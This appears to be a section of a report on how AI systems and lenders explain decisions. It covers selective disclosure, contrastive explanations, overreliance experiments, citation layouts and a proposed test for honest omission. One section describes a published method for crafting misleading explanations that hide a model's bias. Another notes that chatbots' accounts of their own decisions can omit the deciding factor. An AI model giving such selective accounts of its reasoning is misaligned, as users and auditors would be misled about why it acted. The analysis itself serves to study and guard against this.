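In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice wrote that people in conversation expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to say only what he believes and has evidence for, and to stay relevant. A retailer explaining a recommendation gives too much information if it lists 400 factors, and too little if it mentions repair records but not the commission that decided the ranking.

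People use these expectations to work out what a speaker means, so they also draw conclusions from what he leaves out. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher would otherwise have praised his work. A buyer who reads three reasons for a recommendation likewise assumes those reasons mattered most. That assumption makes short explanations useful, but it also lets a retailer deceive the buyer without writing anything false.

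In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. He found that they select one or two causes from many, and that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. Someone explaining a house fire mentions the faulty heater but not the oxygen in the air, because the house next door had oxygen too and didn't burn. So an explanation can be short without being defective. But Miller's finding only describes how people explain things, and people also select causes to make themselves look good.

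*Artificial agents' explainability to support trust* (Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues, 2022) identifies two main limits of explanations: they only approximate how a system works, and they can be plausible but untrue. It recommends keeping explanations open to questions, so people can ask about what the first version left out.

### A short account first, with more on request

Layered disclosure gives people a short account first and more detail when they ask for it. Software designers have long hidden advanced controls in a similar way. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) proposed this approach for explanations after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. The program gave each of 600 words a weight and added up the weights of those the writer had used. One version showed only the overall rating, and another also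 coloured each word according to its effect on the rating.

In the first study, 74 people tried both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they were evenly split on which version they preferred. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, although answers to a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

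About a quarter of those who preferred the plain version, which gave less information about how the program worked, thought that version took the whole context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same program, which looked only at individual words.

The second study consisted of interviews with 12 students. Half saw the coloured words as they wrote, and the others saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the few most important words. One wanted to press the button again for a further explanation and was disappointed that there wasn't one.

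Springer and Whittaker used these reactions to design a sequence. The user would first see the rating, then a sentence about the method, then the most influential words, and then the remaining words and details of the data and the model. They didn't test this sequence, so the studies give reasons to try it but no evidence that it works.

They also suggested that early feedback might hide possible errors while users form a simple idea of how the system works. This would be a dishonest way to save space. One participant had written that they felt "isolated", their most negative thought, and reasonably thought less of the program after seeing that it had marked the word as unimportant. The program's ratings were typically wrong by about 16 points out of 100, so people who never saw such errors could easily trust it more than it deserved.

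Detail can mislead people too. The program treated "I" as a slightly negative word, and several students thought this was a mistake. But Springer and Whittaker cite research that links frequent use of "I" with low mood. Explaining that research in a sentence would have helped the students more than hiding the word.

### Explaining one outcome against another

A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one outcome rather than another. For example, the lender's statement that lower card use would have reversed its refusal explains why it refused rather than approved. To explain why one product ranks above another, a system needs to mention only the factors on which they differ.

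Suppose a shopping assistant gives each dishwasher points for four factors and recommends the one with the highest total. The numbers are invented.

| Machine | Repairs | Price | Water use | Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 18 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 63 |
| C | 32 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 61 |

If the buyer asks why the assistant recommended A rather than B, the answer is short:

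12 (repairs) − 5 (price) = 7

A costs more but has a better repair record. Water use and commission don't appear because A and B scored the same on them. If she asks why it recommended A rather than C, the answer is quite different:

15 (commission) − 2 (repairs) − 4 (price) = 9

C is cheaper and more reliable, and A beat it only because of the commission. Each explanation is true and fully answers its own question, but a retailer could hide the commission by always comparing A with B.

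The buyer should therefore be able to choose the comparison. This only helps if she knows of a sensible alternative, and she may never have heard of C. The assistant could also compare A with C, the machine that would have won without the commission.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) cites earlier research finding that users often prefer concise, contrastive and actionable explanations. But people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them judge a system. In the Delft experiment, for instance, the explanations that raised trust ratings were not the ones that made trust more appropriate.

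### Making an answer cheap to check

Some contrastive explanations show why an AI recommended A over B without giving the buyer any way to check whether the recommendation is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues note this limit in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that explanations reduce over-reliance, which they define as accepting an AI's wrong answers, when the explanations make those answers much easier to check.

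Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

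In the first study, which had 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions. The estimated effect was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds. If so, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were almost six times as high without the path, with a plausible range of about 2.4 to 16 times.

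Another group received the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who had no explanation. The list and the highlighted path contained the same information, but checking the list meant tracing every step by hand.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. In another of their studies, a correct answer earned 1 cent in half the mazes and 50 cents in the rest. If an AI is wrong a quarter of the time, catching every mistake is worth at most a quarter of a cent per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. People followed fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate.

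The most striking result came from a version in which the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But only 15 people saw it, with three wrong suggestions each, and zero out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent. The design would also be odd in a real product, because a program that can tell its path has crossed a wall should look for another path.

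Mazes suit this method unusually well because a maze has one correct exit, and these explanations contained everything people needed to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier started two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant text highlighted. They stopped both early because the effect didn't look large. They think the task was too easy, since people could skim even the longer passages for the answer.

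These studies used a simulated AI and predate today's chatbots. Later experiments with language models offer partial support. In the exam experiment, people who saw DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only its answers. This may be because a long argument about physics, like the list of steps, takes a lot of work to check. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

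A user can check an answer without knowing how the system reached it. The highlighted path would be just as useful if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the path afterwards. A link to independent repair statistics would let the dishwasher buyer confirm that A rarely breaks down, but not that the assistant recommended it for that reason. The link would help her decide whether to follow the advice, but she would need other evidence to judge the assistant's integrity.

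### Asking people to decide first

Designers can also change when people see an explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. In the first, people made their own decision and could change it after seeing the advice. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

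The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements with an explanation, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Other participants either received the advice and explanation immediately or had no AI.

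| | No AI | Immediate explanation | The three designs, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right when the AI was wrong. But people still did much better on those meals without the AI, and across all the meals the designs were no better than an immediate explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three designs, so the result doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or having to ask.

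Participants found the systems with these designs more complex. Those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings might reject the more protective one.

The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time, up from 2%. Others went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups clearly improved at finding the right ingredient.

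More recent evidence suggests that deciding first is not enough when people can read a language model's reasoning. In the hiring experiment, everyone made a prediction before seeing the AI's recommendation, but those who read its reasoning still made less use of information only they had. Because everyone predicted first, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done otherwise.

### Where to put the sources

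A chatbot that searches the web can cite dozens of sources in one conversation, and its designers have to decide how many of the details to show at once. He and Liu tested four layouts with 372 people, who used a chatbot built on a Perplexity model to research a short essay on a policy question such as universal health care. Everyone had to ask the chatbot at least four questions and cite at least four sources. The layouts gave the same details about each source but put them in different places:

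- a list that opened when people clicked a button;
- a card that appeared when they pointed at a citation;
- a set of cards at the end of each reply;
- a sidebar that placed each card next to the sentence it supported.

Another language model scored the critical thinking in the essays. With few citations, people who had the sidebar scored lower than people who had the list behind a button. As the number of citations grew, the sidebar group gained on them and overtook them. He and Liu estimated the difference in overall score as

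−0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations,

which reaches zero at 18 citations. Because the figures are rounded, the true crossing point in their model could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. The average participant saw about 26 citations over the whole conversation.

He and Liu suggest that the sidebar worked as an external memory, which fits what psychologists know about how few things people can keep in mind at once. But they assigned only the layouts at random, not the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked and how long they continued. Curious or careful participants may therefore have seen more citations. Researchers should repeat the study with the number of citations under their control.

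The layouts had no significant effect on trust or on how transparent people thought the chatbot was. Every layout let people read the sources, but they seldom did. On average, they spent between 23 and 69 seconds reading sources in sessions that typically lasted about 23 minutes. They read most when the list was behind a button, perhaps because someone who opens a list intends to read it.

This is one of the few experiments on presentation to use a recent language model, but it measured essay quality, not whether people caught the chatbot's mistakes. The short reading times suggest that people won't see much of the information that layered disclosure leaves for them to open.

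### A selection designed to deceive

All these methods give the person writing the explanation some control over what people notice. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how someone could abuse that control. They developed a way to generate misleading explanations of a model whose workings users can't see, and tested them on experts in the field where the model would be used. The explanations led the experts to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected, by leaving out factors they would have objected to.

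Part of the danger is that an explanation can match a model's results closely and still hide its bias. Suppose a lender's model penalises applicants from a poor district. Of 100 applicants, 50 live there, and 48 of those rent their homes. Among the 50 who live elsewhere, only two rent. An explanation that says the model penalises renters would correctly predict whether the model penalises 96 of the 100 applicants:

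48 renters in the district + 48 homeowners elsewhere = 96

An auditor who tested only how well the explanation predicted results would rate it highly. The four remaining applicants show that it is misleading, because the model penalises the two homeowners in the district but not the two renters outside it. A better test is to change only an applicant's postcode and see whether the result changes.

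The same thing can happen without intent to deceive. Vredenburgh would allow simpler rules, but if staff choose them only by how closely they match the model, they may accidentally pick one based on renting, which would mislead applicants just as much.

The experiment predates modern chatbots, whose accounts of their own decisions can leave out the deciding factor even though nobody chose to hide it.

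### A test of honest selection

One way to tell honest omissions from misleading ones is to ask whether the omitted part would change what the person concludes or does. If it would, the short account should include it, or at least a statement that something relevant is missing. This test is the report's own proposal, not an established standard.

In the original loan example, the applicant lost 40 points for a missed payment, 35 for card use and 15 for a short credit history. That left her with 610 points, 30 short of the cut-off. A notice with these three reasons omits the 47 features that didn't lower her score. Adding them wouldn't change her view of the refusal or what she could do about it, so the lender can honestly leave them out.

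The lender should include even the smallest deduction in its explanation, although recovering those 15 points wouldn't be enough to get her the loan. If they came from a mistake about her credit history, correcting it would halve the 30 points she'd otherwise have to recover by using her card less, so leaving out the deduction could change what she does.

Now suppose she made every payment and lost the 40 points because of her postcode. The lender sends a notice saying that she lost points for card use and a short credit history, and that lower card use would raise her score to 645. Every statement is true, and the advice would work. She would probably conclude that the lender refused her because of how she manages her money, and start paying down her card.

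If the notice included the postcode, she would learn that she would have scored 650 and got the loan if she had lived somewhere else. She might complain, ask a regulator whether the rule is lawful, or go to another lender. The omission changes what she concludes and what she does, so the notice fails the test. It would fail even if the postcode rule were legal, because she may still have good reason to object to it.

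This example also shows the value of an account whose numbers add up. If the notice gives the starting score, the deductions and the final score, the applicant can see that 40 points are missing:

700 − 35 − 15 = 650, not 610

To hide the postcode, the lender would have to remove some of the figures or give the 40 points a vague label such as "other factors". The label also fails the test because it leaves out the one detail that would have changed her mind.

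### Where the test is weak

The lender knows what it left out, but it benefits from deciding that the omission doesn't matter, so an experiment would be more reliable than its opinion. Researchers could give one group of people the short notice and another group the same notice with the omitted fact, then ask people in both groups what they conclude and what they would do. If 5% of the first group would complain, compared with 40% of the second, the omission is misleading.

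The second group shouldn't receive the full list of 50 features, since many people would overlook the postcode and the omission would seem harmless. Someone independent should also choose which facts to test. Otherwise the lender could test only the 47 features that didn't hurt the applicant and announce that its notice had passed.

Facts that don't matter individually can matter together. If 30 minor features each lower an applicant's score by one point, knowing about any one of them wouldn't change her conclusion, but together they account for the whole gap between 610 and 640. The test therefore has to be applied to all the omitted facts together. A notice could give the total, 30 points from 30 small deductions, and offer the list.

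People also differ in what would change their minds. A dishwasher's noise may decide the purchase for someone who sleeps next to the kitchen and not matter to anyone else. The assistant can ask about such things or put them in a second layer. It is harder to say how many people a fact must matter to before it belongs in the first layer. The number alone is not enough, because a rule that harms one applicant in 100 may be the one that applicant most needs to know about.

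Some facts change people's conclusions because people misunderstand them, as when the students thought the E-meter had misjudged the word "I". The test would require disclosing these facts, which would then need an explanation, making the account longer. Other facts, such as the patterns a fraud check looks for, would help people cheat. For those, the lender can only admit that it is withholding something.

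The most serious weakness is that nobody can apply the test to a factor they don't know about. A neural network might never receive an applicant's postcode but infer her district from where she shops. The lender's staff could then write a notice in good faith that leaves out the deciding factor. They can look for such effects by changing the inputs, but they will find only the ones they think to look for. In an honest notice, they would explain what they checked and admit that other factors may have played a part. Applicants may find this unsatisfying, but it would at least stop them from assuming the reasons are complete.

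### Whether tailored accounts are paternalistic

A system could give different explanations to people with different needs. Springer and Whittaker suggest studying whether traits such as a need for control affect how people react to transparency, so that designers could profile users and personalise explanations for them. A person who dislikes detail would then get less of it.

One objection is that this is paternalistic. The company would decide how much someone can handle, perhaps without telling her, and she couldn't object to a reason it had left out because of her profile. The company would also have a motive to get the profile wrong, since a lender that can predict who enjoys detail can probably also predict who is likely to complain. If two neighbours receive different explanations of the same postcode penalty, comparing letters may not show them that it affected them both.

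One reply is that nobody loses anything if the full record stays available. Anyone who wants more than the short account can ask for it, and experts can use the full record to check the short account. This answers the charge that the company is deciding what people may know, as long as the record is easy to find and the short account mentions it.

Providing a full record behind a short notice doesn't answer the charge that the company is deciding what people will know. Most people read only the first layer, as the short reading times in He and Liu's study suggest, so the company still decides what they learn when it chooses what to put there. An applicant also has no reason to open the full record if the short notice has convinced her that card use was the problem. A complete record therefore can't make up for a first layer that fails the test.

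Letting users choose how much detail they see avoids much of the objection. They can ask for more when they have time and less when they are busy, whereas a system that relies on a profile has to guess what they want from their past behaviour. Designs that make people decide first or wait are paternalistic in a different way, because they require effort that people may not want to make. That is easier to justify for a bank clerk deciding on somebody else's loan than for a buyer spending her own money on a dishwasher.

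Some tailoring is harmless. A lender can translate its notice, use simpler words or read it aloud to a blind applicant, as long as the reasons for the refusal stay the same.
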